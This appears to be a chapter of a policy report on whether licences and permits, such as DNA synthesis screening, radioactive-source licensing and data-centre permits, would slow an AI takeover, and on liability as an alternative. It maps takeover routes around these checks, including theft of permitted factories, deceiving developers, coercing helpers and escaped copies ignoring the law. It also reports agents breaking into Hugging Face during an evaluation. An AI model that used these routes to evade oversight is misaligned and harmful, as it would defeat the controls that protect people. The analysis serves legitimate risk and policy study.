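Unlike buyers of knives, buyers of explosives need permission too. American law requires a federal licence or permit to receive most explosives, and Britain requires a certificate from the police. Laws on machine guns are stricter. Private citizens in the United States can own only machine guns registered before May 1986, and in Britain they need authority from the Home Secretary.

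Radio regulators exempt much low-power equipment, such as Wi-Fi routers, from licensing. Satellites are not exempt, but refusing a licence doesn't physically prevent a launch. In January 2018 an Indian rocket carried four small satellites into orbit for Swarm Technologies, an American start-up, after the Federal Communications Commission had refused to authorise them. The company later paid $900,000 to settle the case.

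### Planning permission and grid connections

A new data centre usually needs planning permission in Britain, and some combination of zoning approval, building permits and environmental permits in the United States. English councils are supposed to decide large applications within 13 weeks, or 16 if the project needs an environmental assessment, though developers often agree to wait longer. EU countries have their own planning systems but share rules on environmental assessment. Officials look at noise, traffic, water and emissions, but not at what the servers will compute.

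Getting an electricity connection often takes longer. The network company has to confirm that it can supply the site, and may need to build new lines and substations first. The developer needs the company's approval, but this is often a contract rather than a licence. Part of the delay is physical, because transformers would take just as long to obtain if no approval were required.

Developers have ways to shorten both waits. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI opened its Colossus data centre in a disused appliance factory in Memphis, and says the work took 122 days. It ran gas turbines there before it had an air-quality permit, arguing that temporary turbines were exempt. Environmental groups disputed this. The county granted a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025, about a year after the site started operating.

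Smaller installations may need neither approval. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts. The 95 servers at the limit of the American rule on foreign rentals would therefore draw:

95 × 10.2 ≈ 969 kilowatts

Cooling adds to the power the servers need, but many factories already have a power connection larger than one megawatt. A company that moved the servers into such a building might need only an electrician and routine building permits.

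### Synthetic DNA mostly needs no licence

Ordering custom DNA generally doesn't require official permission, though many people assume it does. The customer sends a supplier a genetic sequence, and the supplier makes the molecule and mails it. The AI system in the mail-order story buys this service.

In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who heads a DNA company, describes how suppliers usually screen orders. They compare each order with known pathogens and toxins. If they find a match, they investigate the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Gammack wants the government to make these checks compulsory, because a supplier that skips them can win business from one that doesn't.

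| Place | Required of sellers in late 2026 | Voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Certification to supply federally funded buyers, in full from October 2027 | Screening orders from everyone else |
| Britain | Apparently no general duty to screen | Following government guidance from 2024 |
| EU | No general duty; the Commission proposed one in December 2025 | Industry screening |

Other laws apply to a few orders. For example, American pathogen rules cover certain viral DNA, and export controls cover some sequences. The United States health department also publishes voluntary recommendations for all suppliers, described in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*.

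The American certification scheme dates from 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify its customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against their whole university.

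The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. A certified machine will have to block any job that approved screening software hasn't authorised. Unlike most of the controls described so far, this one keeps working after the sale without anyone having to inspect the buyer.

The policy does not cover privately funded companies and individuals. Suppliers may choose to screen all their customers the same way, but NTI notes that nothing requires them to, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. If an AI system ordered through a private company, whether the order was screened would depend on the supplier.

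Congress could close this gap. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes a bill, introduced in January 2026, that would require the Commerce Department to make suppliers screen both orders and customers. The House has its own bill, and neither had become law by mid-November. Mandatory screening has unusually wide support. The heads of the major AI companies joined biologists and AI sceptics in asking for it in a June letter, published in GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*.

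American law would still cover only part of the market. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* puts China's share of the world's DNA suppliers at about 34%. But Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers who want American customers may adopt American standards anyway.

Members of the main industry group, which screen voluntarily, handle an estimated 80% of DNA synthesis worldwide. That sounds close to complete, but it measures the volume of DNA and not the number of suppliers. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set a goal for 2030 that more than 80% of suppliers screen orders and customers, and that 90% correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applies to the suppliers that screen, the share that would catch a dangerous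 order is:

0.8 × 0.9 = 72%

More than a quarter of suppliers would still miss it. This makes the reporting duty in the new American policy important, because one supplier's refusal protects nobody else unless the authorities hear about it.

Screening software also needs constant maintenance. A study published in *Science* in October 2025 found that the software could miss some sequences redesigned by AI, according to the Hindustan Times article *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The tests took place on computers and didn't show that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous. Screening companies issued fixes before the study appeared. Monrad and colleagues, who fund work on screening, accept that screening may one day become less reliable than they had hoped, and say they would then change their priorities.

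### How the gates fared in tests

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has tested the controls on radioactive material three times. Its investigators applied for licences in the first two tests and tried to order material in the third. The table also includes a test of DNA suppliers that Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, ran with the FBI's approval and described to the Senate in July 2024.

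| Test | What investigators attempted | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, 2007 | Licence applications | 2 | 1 |
| GAO, 2016 | Licence applications | 3 | 1 |
| GAO, 2022 | Orders for radioactive material | 3 | 2 |
| Esvelt, 2024 | Orders for DNA | 38 | 36 |

World Nuclear News' *Lapses exposed at the NRC* reports that one of the two applications in 2007 resulted in a licence and that the investigators withdrew the other. In 2016, GAO judged the controls effective in two of its three cases.

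Two of the five applications resulted in licences, which shows that an unsuitable applicant could get one, but five applications are too few for a good estimate of how often that would happen. Even if the five had been a random sample, the result would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 5% and 85%. The rules also changed between the tests, so the later applicants faced different checks.

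The DNA result is harder to dismiss as bad luck, because almost every supplier sent what the team ordered. The orders were for DNA from the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic (Esvelt, 2024, *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*). The team received DNA rather than a working virus, so the test measured the suppliers' checks and not anyone's ability to make a weapon.

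After the 2007 test, the NRC suspended its licensing programme while it looked for the cause. It issued new guidance with additional screening criteria on 12 June that year, according to GAO. The NRC responded more slowly to GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), which recommended two changes to make licences easier to verify and harder to misuse. The NRC agreed with the aims and reminded licence holders of their existing duties, and its staff drafted a new rule. In March 2024 the commissioners said they were "unable to reach a decision" on it, so the rule lapsed (NRC, 2024).

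Both recommendations were still open in March 2026. The NRC expected to finish testing new licence security features in early 2027. The NRC's *Government Accountability Office Recommendations Addressing the Security of Radiological Sources* lists seven priority recommendations that remained open in 2025, from four GAO reports.

Meanwhile, the NRC has been rewriting its rules with a different aim. In May 2026, NRC (2026) proposed to reduce the burden of licensing radioactive material. A month earlier, NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026) proposed to revise the security rules for the most dangerous quantities of this material. Reducing paperwork doesn't necessarily weaken security, but anyone judging the final rules should check whether they address GAO's findings.

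US policy on DNA synthesis got worse before it improved. The *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that followed good practice. The Trump administration dropped it in 2025 and did not replace it until November 2026. Under the new policy, NIST will run its own tests of both suppliers and their software. This may be the most useful change, because suppliers previously attested to their own compliance.

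### Thieves, insiders and states

A licensing office reviews only the people who apply. *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*, from Homeland Security News Wire, reports that American investigators have found unlicensed biological laboratories by accident. It also mentions the theft of biological material. A thief is already breaking the law, and not having a permit only adds another offence.

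Insiders are harder to deal with because they already have access. In 2001 someone posted anthrax to American journalists and politicians, infecting 22 people, five of whom died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist who worked with anthrax at an army laboratory. He died before any trial, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone didn't prove the case. Congress responded to the attacks in 2002 by tightening the controls on dangerous pathogens and requiring the FBI checks on staff.

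Those checks would offer little protection against an AI system that a registered laboratory already uses. The FBI vets the people who have access to the pathogens, but not the software that plans their experiments. The laboratory's staff and managers would have to notice that something was wrong.

States can exempt themselves from licensing entirely. In 1979 an accidental release of anthrax from a military plant killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Officials blamed contaminated meat, but investigators later traced the outbreak to the plant. The Soviet Union had joined the treaty banning biological weapons, but no Soviet licensing office would have refused the army a permit. The same problem arises in *AI 2027*, where governments want the AI systems' factories built.

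### Permission to act, not to know

Licences for dangerous activities usually cover materials and the work done with them, but rarely what people know. *Options for Synthetic DNA Order Screening, Revisited* (DiEuliis, 2017) points out that the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses are freely available on the internet. A laboratory must register before it stores a listed virus, but a student can read the virus's genome without registering.

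This gap matters more as AI systems get better at design. Hindustan Times describes a study published in August 2026 in which AI designed the genomes of 16 working viruses. The viruses infect bacteria, not people, and could help doctors develop new treatments. The pathogen rules require registration when a laboratory handles listed material, so registration does not check earlier design work on a computer.

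Nuclear weapons are an important exception. American law treats information about their design as secret even if a private citizen works it out independently. In 1979 the government obtained a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case after another publication printed similar information. The technology export controls described earlier are a narrower exception.

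### Materials that are scarce and guarded

Licences work best when the licensed activity also requires something physical that is hard to get. Nuclear weapons need highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which only a few countries produce, in large and expensive plants. Governments keep the material under armed guard, and international inspectors count much of what is in civilian use. An applicant who deceived a licensing office would still have to find a supplier willing to hand over the material.

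In the early 1990s, Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult with trained scientists among its members, looked for uranium in Australia and sought nuclear weapons in Russia, but it obtained neither a weapon nor the material for one. It did make the nerve agent sarin, and killed 13 people with it on the Tokyo underground in 1995. One case can't prove that the scarcity of nuclear material made the difference, since nuclear weapons are also harder to make than sarin, but no non-state group is known to have acquired a nuclear weapon.

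The same may be true of the most dangerous radioactive sources. GAO's investigators didn't try to buy them in 2022 because the licensing and tracking requirements are stricter, according to Physics Today's *Government sting acquires dirty bomb materials*. Their decision suggests that the stricter controls deter people, but it doesn't show whether those controls would stop someone who tried to buy a source.

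For decades, smallpox was the best biological example. After doctors eradicated the disease, governments agreed to keep the virus in only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. But in 2014, American government scientists found forgotten vials in a storeroom near Washington, and some of the virus was still alive. More importantly, as ChinaTalk notes, the virus's genetic sequence is now public. Keeping smallpox scarce therefore also depends on DNA suppliers checking their orders, not only on guarding the freezers.

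## Testing whether a licence lies on the critical path

The family waiting for a building permit could move into a factory-built cabin instead, so the permit didn't necessarily affect when they got a home. Takeover scenarios have more steps and more substitutes, so working out whether a licence affects the timing takes a diagram and some arithmetic.

### Drawing the routes

The diagram starts from the goal and works backwards through the steps needed to reach it. An AND joins steps that are all required, as a bakery needs both flour and an oven. An OR joins alternatives, such as two mills that could each supply the flour. Safety engineers use similar diagrams, called fault trees, to work out how an aircraft or a power station could fail.

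Each step has two labels, its duration and its gate, if any. When steps must happen in sequence, their durations add up. When required steps can run at the same time, the slowest one determines the finish time. At an OR, where any one of several options is enough, the fastest one does.

Two tests show whether the gates matter:

1. Route test: does every route to the goal contain a gated step?
2. Delay test: how much later does the AI system reach the goal if officials delay or refuse the gated steps?

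If the answer to the route test is no, an AI would still have a route to takeover if every licence were refused. That route may be slow, so refusing licences can delay a takeover even when it can't prevent one.

Suppose the gated route takes G days of work plus W days of waiting for permission, and the fastest ungated route takes U days. The gate delays the goal by:

min(G + W, U) − min(G, U)

Here "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. The family's house took 25 weeks of work, and the permit added three weeks of waiting. With a cabin available in week 26, the permit's effect was:

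min(28, 26) − min(25, 26) = 1 week

A gate can add a delay of at most U − G, because once the wait is long enough to make the ungated route faster, further delay by officials has no effect. The same limit applies to a refusal, which is equivalent to an endless wait.

### Minimal cut sets

A cut set is a group of steps that leaves no route open if they all fail. It is minimal if restoring any one step would reopen a route.

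Suppose an AI system's project needs computing power and helpers, and the system can get each in several ways:

- Computing power (any one of these)
  - Renting it
  - Buying it
  - Using a company's own machines
- Helpers (any one of these)
  - Hiring people
  - Persuading people

There are 3 × 2 = 6 routes and two minimal cut sets: all three sources of computing power, and both ways to find helpers. If a government licensed renting and hiring, four of the six routes would require a licence. But the system could still buy computers and persuade helpers, so refusing every application would not stop the project.

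### A worked example with invented numbers

In scenario A, an AI system works through existing companies and government departments. It needs four things, one after another. The durations are invented, only to illustrate the method.

| Required step | Ungated option | Option that needs a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 10 days | 130 days, including 90 waiting for permission |
| Money | 150 days | 400 days, including 200 waiting |
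| Helpers | 40 days | 60 days, including 15 waiting |
| Authority from institutions | 500 days | None |

The system takes the option that needs no licence at each step and finishes in 700 days. Although the table lists a licensed option for three of the four steps, refusing every licence wouldn't delay the system. Abolishing the licences wouldn't speed it up either, because the licensed options would be slower even without the wait for a licence.

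In scenario B, the system can't act until it has built its own industry, including power stations and factories. This takes 900 days, of which 400 are spent waiting for permits. Every route now includes a step that needs a permit, so officials could stop the system by refusing permits. Even if they grant them all, the wait delays the system by 400 days.

Those 400 days count in full only if nothing useful happens during them. If the transformers would have taken 150 days to arrive anyway, abolishing the permits would save 250 days.

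Now suppose a friendly government cuts the time for permits to 30 days. The system then finishes in 530 days. The law still requires the same permits and officials could still refuse them, but the delay they cause has fallen from 400 days to 30.

| Scenario | With permits | If permits were abolished | If officials refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: existing institutions | 700 days | 700 days | 700 days |
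| B: own industry | 900 days | 500 days | Never |
| B with a friendly government | 530 days | 500 days | Never |

If both routes were open, the system could give up on its own industry and work through institutions instead. The permits in scenario B would then cost it:

min(900, 700) − min(500, 700) = 200 days

An analyst who had looked only at scenario B would credit the permits with twice as much delay. The same mistake happens whenever an analyst leaves a workable route off the diagram. Including a route that wouldn't work makes a useful licence requirement look pointless.

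### When gates work most of the time

So far each gate has either held or not, but real checks sometimes fail. Suppose an AI system has five alternative ways to do something, and each has a check that blocks it with a probability of 0.9. If the checks fail independently, the chance that they block all five is:

0.9^5 ≈ 59%

The system therefore has a 41% chance of getting past at least one of the five checks, even though each check looks good on its own. For all five to block it with 95% probability, each would have to work about 99% of the time.

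Required steps have the opposite effect. If the system must complete five steps, and each has an independent check that blocks it only 30% of the time, the chance that at least one check stops it is:

1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 83%

So five mediocre checks in a row can be better than five good ones side by side.

Independence is a strong assumption. If all five alternatives relied on the same identity database, one error might open them all together, and the chance of blocking everything could be as high as 90%. If the failures never coincided, that chance would be 50%. It is also lower than these figures if the system can retry after a refusal.

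### Two ways of filling in the diagram

People who disagree about AI takeover tend to draw different diagrams. Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Soares add alternatives, while their critics add required steps.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky expects AI systems to mix methods, for example by deceiving the company that runs them while they recruit a few important allies. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares similarly write that an AI could get people's help by paying, blackmailing or tricking them, or just by asking. They compare such an AI to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison, and say a superintelligent one might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. They blame a "failure of imagination" for the belief that AI systems are stuck inside computers.

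Neither text discusses licences. But if every obstacle has this many ways around it, the decisive steps probably don't depend on official permission.

The best-known opposing view comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) distinguishes what an AI system can do from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. They accept that capabilities will keep growing, but think people can stop capable systems from becoming powerful, because organisations adopt technology slowly and a system would have to prove reliable in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with major ones. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds that many limits on AI systems' power are, and should be, external to the systems.

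Farrell and Shalizi (2026) are also sceptical, and in *AI as Social Technology* they criticise writers who treat artificial general intelligence as a magical solvent for human institutions.

Slow adoption may not be due to licences. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that electricity did little to raise productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners had to rearrange their buildings around production lines, and managers had to learn to organise the work differently. Abolishing permits wouldn't have saved them that effort. On the diagram, these delays belong in the duration label, not the gate label.

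Licences mattered in other cases. Narayanan and Kapoor think Cruise, a driverless-taxi company, fell behind its rival Waymo in large part because it lost its licence. A driverless-taxi company can't get around licensing, because its cars must use public roads, where anyone can see them crash.

The disagreement comes down to whether an AI system needs its own industry before open conflict, whether it obeys the law while it is weak, and whether institutions would help it. The answers determine how much licences matter:

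| Needs its own industry first? | Obeys the law? | Has a government's help? | Do licences delay it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Either | Only if some other gated step has no equally fast substitute |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes, by 400 days in the example |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Slightly, by 30 days in the example |
| Yes | No | No | Only if officials notice and stop the work |

### Does an AI system need its own industry first?

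In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Cotra describes an AI population that could survive and grow indefinitely without humans, and thinks this is plausible within five to ten years. It would have to run the mines, power stations and chip factories it depends on. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, debates the forecast with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics. Cotra thinks self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

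Cotra thinks an AI population would need to be self-sufficient before killing everyone, because until then it would depend on people to keep its computers running. She guesses that tens of millions of people currently do that work.

Lasting control, however, doesn't require killing anyone. An AI system that kept people working could take power first and build robots later, when it controlled the offices that issue permits. In *AI 2027*, most of the robot factories come after humans have probably lost their last chance to stay in control. Lee agrees that an AI system could in theory run a society by directing people through cameras and earpieces, perhaps a decade or more before robots could replace them. But he hopes people wouldn't put up with it, and he thinks the system would need far more than a few thousand people.

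Cotra notes that an AI system might find the people it needs through coercion or among willing defectors once a few hundred or a few thousand are enough. If it needs tens of millions, it needs something closer to a government.

Robots could reduce the number. Cotra understands that manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, and asks whether one could extrapolate if production kept doubling. Starting from 10,000 in the first year, the total after ten years would be:

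10,000 × (2^10 − 1) ≈ 10.2 million

After 12 years there would be about 41 million robots, enough to match Cotra's guess if each replaced one person and none wore out. Lee particularly doubts that last condition. A robot whose elbow motor fails after a week is a poor replacement for a person who can work for decades. He also doesn't think today's robots have good enough hands.

Lee's best evidence is Starship, a company whose small robots deliver lunch along pavements. The robots worked well when he visited six years earlier, and he expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since, but they still aren't. He suspects the causes are engineering problems, the cost of maintenance staff and low profit margins, none of which is a licensing requirement. However, he mentions regulatory approval as one reason Waymo's expansion takes years.

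Unwritten knowledge is another limit on what an AI could do in the physical world. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks, because much of what the staff know isn't written down. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that more capable systems could learn the rest by trial and error.

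If Lee is right, these limits would hold in scenario B no matter how friendly the government was. They make up the 500 days that remain once the permits are gone, and in reality that part could take decades.

The permits would matter less in two cases. Ajeya Cotra thinks superintelligent systems might skip conventional robots by directing laboratory research towards tiny self-replicating machines, although Lee expects that this technology could take decades to develop. People might also build the industry for their own purposes. In a forum post, Cotra describes a later stage at which every country relies on a fully automated military, and says takeover would then be "trivial". By then, companies and armies would already have obtained whatever permits they needed.

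### Does it obey the law while it is weak?

Like the family that starts building without a permit, an AI system that ignores a licence loses time only if officials find out.

Karnofsky expects AI systems to mostly behave until they can win, just as rebels avoid attacking a government when they have no chance of winning. He expects scattered incidents, but not enough to make the world stop using AI. In the meantime, the systems' human allies would officially own any property the systems used, so the authorities would have trouble recognising the danger. The systems would presumably apply for permits when they needed them, or have their allies apply.

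A system's caution may depend on its chances of taking over. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that classic arguments about AI risk assume takeover would be easy. If it is difficult, a system has more to lose by trying, and seeking power illegally becomes a harder choice, though the system might still judge a small crime worth the risk.

How much a licence slows an AI also depends on whether the AI has escaped. In a comment on Xu and Shulman's story about an escaped model, Daniel Kokotajlo points out that the copy still inside the company works under legal and ethical restrictions that the escaped copy can ignore. The company, though, can call on the government for help, including military force. Licences would therefore slow the company's copy more than the escaped one, which is the opposite of what a regulator would want.

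Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that dangerous systems would get this far. In their example, a robot told to fetch paper clips as quickly as possible ignores traffic laws or tries to steal, so its owners shut it down and redesign it. A system that only pretends to behave is a harder case, but they regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on, partly by examining the system's internals.

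OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face even though they were far from able to take over the world. This is the best recent evidence, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI systems will reliably obey the law while they are weak. But the agents were taking part in a hacking evaluation, so we can infer little from their behaviour about a system that was deliberately waiting for an opportunity.

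Narayanan and Kapoor have also narrowed what slow adoption can explain. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they write that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt a technology. They are discussing human attackers, but the point applies equally to an AI system that steals what it needs. To stop attacks, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on defences spread across society, such as better cybersecurity and screening of DNA orders.

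That essay also opposes licensing the release of AI models, because restricting who has the technology relies on a single chokepoint. A breakthrough that made models cheap to train could defeat it. The essay contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which need scarce enriched uranium. In the diagram, a single chokepoint is a minimal cut set with one member, and it works very well as long as nobody finds another route.

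### Would institutions help it?

Scenario A depends on people giving an AI system authority, and in scenario B a friendly government gives it authority by issuing permits. Yudkowsky and Soares think many people would help willingly. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a model that tended to flatter people, many users demanded it back, although the model hadn't been trying to win supporters. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention a language model that caused hundreds of people to turn up for a nonexistent Halloween parade.

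These examples show that software can move crowds by accident. But helping a system take power could require a far greater sacrifice than asking for a favourite chatbot or turning up for a parade. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues doesn't settle whether they are right. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier test, in which people could give up a £20 bonus, because people often donate to charity anyway.

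An AI may not need to persuade anyone if organisations hand it authority because doing so is useful. Narayanan and Kapoor have good evidence that organisations are cautious. They compiled about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance. Most relied on statistical methods that were decades old. They also cite a finding from August 2024 that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. AI agents have improved greatly in the two years since then.

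Another of their examples is a tool made by the health-software company Epic to warn doctors about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor use this to explain why careful organisations move slowly, but it is also a counterexample, because hospitals were using the tool before anyone had established that it worked there.

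Governments aren't always cautious either. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler in public posts. Less than a week later, the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies, including xAI. These contracts fall far short of giving an AI command of an army, but they suggest that not every system must first prove itself in minor tasks.

Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis because much of it is classified and it follows different rules. This is a large gap for anyone testing takeover scenarios, because *AI 2027* sets some of its most important persuasion in the military, and a government that fears a rival would have most reason to waive permits there.

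*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* predicts that competitors would lobby hard against any company that had human-level AI to itself, which could delay its permits. But it also predicts that rival governments would push AI into mining, surveillance and weapons because each fears falling behind. How much authority governments and armies give AI systems over the next few years will be better evidence than is now available for either prediction, especially if they grant it before the systems have a good record.

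### Common errors

It is an easy mistake to count licences instead of checking which routes to a takeover require them. A satellite operator may need a launch licence, a spectrum licence and approval for a ground station, but none of these would delay a takeover that doesn't need satellites. A single licence can matter more than all of them if it covers the only source of something essential.

Another mistake is to treat a provider's licence as a check on its customers. A bank's licence belongs beside the step "run a bank", which hardly any takeover scenario contains. The step "open an account" should be labelled "identity check". Putting the bank's licence there would wrongly imply that the AI system has to apply for a licence, which an official could refuse.

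Diagrams also tend to leave out theft, even though a thief often inherits the owner's permits. Suppose that in scenario B the AI system could take over a finished factory complex within 60 days. The owners have already waited for the permits, and the machines will run whoever gives the orders, so the delay from licensing becomes:

min(900, 60) − min(500, 60) = 0 days

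## Choosing between licences and later penalties for people and companies

Most capabilities in takeover scenarios need no licence, so the law relies on lawsuits, fines and prosecutions after something goes wrong. These can work well against people and companies with a lot to lose, but they work badly against anyone who can't pay or is hard to find. After a successful takeover, there might also be no court left to impose them.

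### Four considerations

A town doesn't inspect every garden for dangerous trees. If a branch falls on a neighbour's greenhouse, the neighbour can sue the tree's owner. But the same town may forbid a factory to operate until it has fitted filters to its chimneys.

The economist Steven Shavell explained why both policies can make sense. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations:

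1. Who knows more about the risk, the authorities or the people creating it?
2. Could those people pay for all the harm they might cause?
3. Might they escape a lawsuit?
4. How much would each system cost to run?

Liability suits a rotting tree that might break a neighbour's glass, because the tree's owner can see the rot, can afford to replace the glass and lives next door. It also saves the town the cost of inspecting thousands of healthy trees. Regulation is better suited to factory fumes, which may be invisible and cause illnesses that appear decades later, when the company has closed or can't pay all its victims.

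Administrative cost is a strong argument against licensing everyday acts. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, points out that the costs of a liability system arise only if somebody suffers harm. Officials who licensed every server rental would have to process a vast number of harmless ones, such as a shop renting extra machines for Christmas.

### When a penalty deters

A company that cares only about money will avoid an illegal act if:

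chance of being held liable × penalty > gain

No company can pay more than it owns, so its assets set an upper limit on the penalty. Suppose a firm can gain $1 million by breaking a rule and has a 10% chance of being held liable. The penalty has to exceed:

$1 million ÷ 0.1 = $10 million

If the firm has only $2 million, including the gain, its expected loss is:

0.1 × $2 million = $0.2 million

The firm gains on balance by breaking the rule, and raising the fine to $100 million would not change that because the firm is judgment-proof, meaning that it can't pay what it would owe. To deter it, the authorities would have to raise the chance of liability above 50% or threaten its managers with prison.

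This condition suits acts that nobody should commit, such as deliberately breaking into a stranger's network, but society may want companies to test AI models, as long as they do it carefully. Shavell proposes making companies pay for the harm they cause, so that they have a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

Courts usually apply a negligence rule, under which a company pays for harm it causes only if it took less care than it should have. Under strict liability, it pays no matter how careful it was. In Shavell's analysis, either rule can lead companies to take the right precautions, but the negligence rule doesn't discourage them from doing a risky activity too often.

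Suppose a carefully run test still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $50 million of damage. The expected harm is $50,000 per test. Under a negligence rule, a careful company would not have to pay for the damage, so it would run a test worth only $10,000 to it. Under strict liability, it would have to pay, so it would run only tests worth more than $50,000. The difference matters for companies that run thousands of agents at once.

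### Developers, deployers and infrastructure providers

By Shavell's considerations, the choice between licences and later penalties differs for companies that build AI systems, companies that use them (deployers) and companies that supply computers, payments or other services.

| Party | What does it know? | Can it pay? | Might it escape a lawsuit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | More about the model than officials do | The largest can, for ordinary harm | Yes, if nobody traces the harm to its model |
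| Deployer | What it asked the system to do | Some can, others have almost nothing | Yes, if it is abroad or used a false identity |
| Infrastructure provider | Who the customer is, sometimes | The largest can | Often, because it isn't usually responsible for its customers' acts |

Deployers vary most in their ability to pay for damage. Kolt imagines a user who gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. If the agent caused $5 million of damage, the user might be able to pay only a small part of it. The victim would do better to sue the developer, but would have to show that the developer was also at fault or had sold a defective product.

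Shavell suggests making a second party liable for harm when it has some control over the party that causes it. An employer, for example, usually pays for harm its employees cause at work, which gives it a reason to train them. Some second parties can also act as gatekeepers. If a lender were liable for its borrowers' pollution, it could refuse to finance a dirty factory.

A cloud company that had to pay for damage by its customers' AI agents would have a reason to check those customers, monitor them or demand proof of insurance. These measures would restrict access without a licensing office. But Shavell warns that parties who can be held liable for harm others cause spend money working out their exposure, and that more defendants make lawsuits more expensive. Most customers who rent a server pose less danger than a delivery truck, and Shavell thinks it would probably not be worth making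 a homeowner liable for an accident caused by a truck on its way to the house.

### Barring the excuse that the AI acted alone

In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) cites the case as an example of software promising a price that a company didn't want to offer.

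Since January 2026, a California statute, AB 316, has prevented anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it or that somebody else was partly to blame, and the plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case.

Product liability could go further, because a manufacturer can owe damages for a defective product even if it was careful. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes both negligence claims and strict liability claims for defective design and failure to warn. A California court has agreed to coordinate similar lawsuits in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

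These claims fit a chatbot that millions of people use better than an experimental agent that escapes from a laboratory before anyone has bought it. The EU's new product liability directive expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. But only individuals can claim under it, so a company would need to rely on other laws if an AI agent damaged its servers.

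### Insurance and near misses

Drivers in most countries must have insurance before they use the road, partly because many of them couldn't pay for a serious accident. The same requirement for AI developers would let insurers control who can develop AI, by deciding whom to cover and at what price.

Companies won't always buy enough insurance voluntarily. Shavell gives the example of someone with $10,000 who considers insuring against a $100,000 claim. Without insurance, this person can lose only $10,000, so most of the premium would pay for the $90,000 of losses that would otherwise fall on the victim. Compulsory insurance solves this problem, but a fully insured company has less reason to be careful unless insurers can observe their customers' precautions and charge careless ones more. An insurer would need access to a developer's testing and security records, and it has few past claims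 from which to estimate the risk.

A tax on risk is another option. In Shavell's example, a company with $100,000 has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of pollution damage. It couldn't pay for the damage but could afford a $10,000 tax equal to the expected harm. For AI, the tax office would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, recommends using liability fully and adding a tax only to make up for the chance that injurers escape a lawsuit.

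Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed making developers pay for the risk of catastrophes that no court could compensate. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that could have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the risk the developer had taken. Weil would also require insurance and impose strict liability on the most dangerous AI development.

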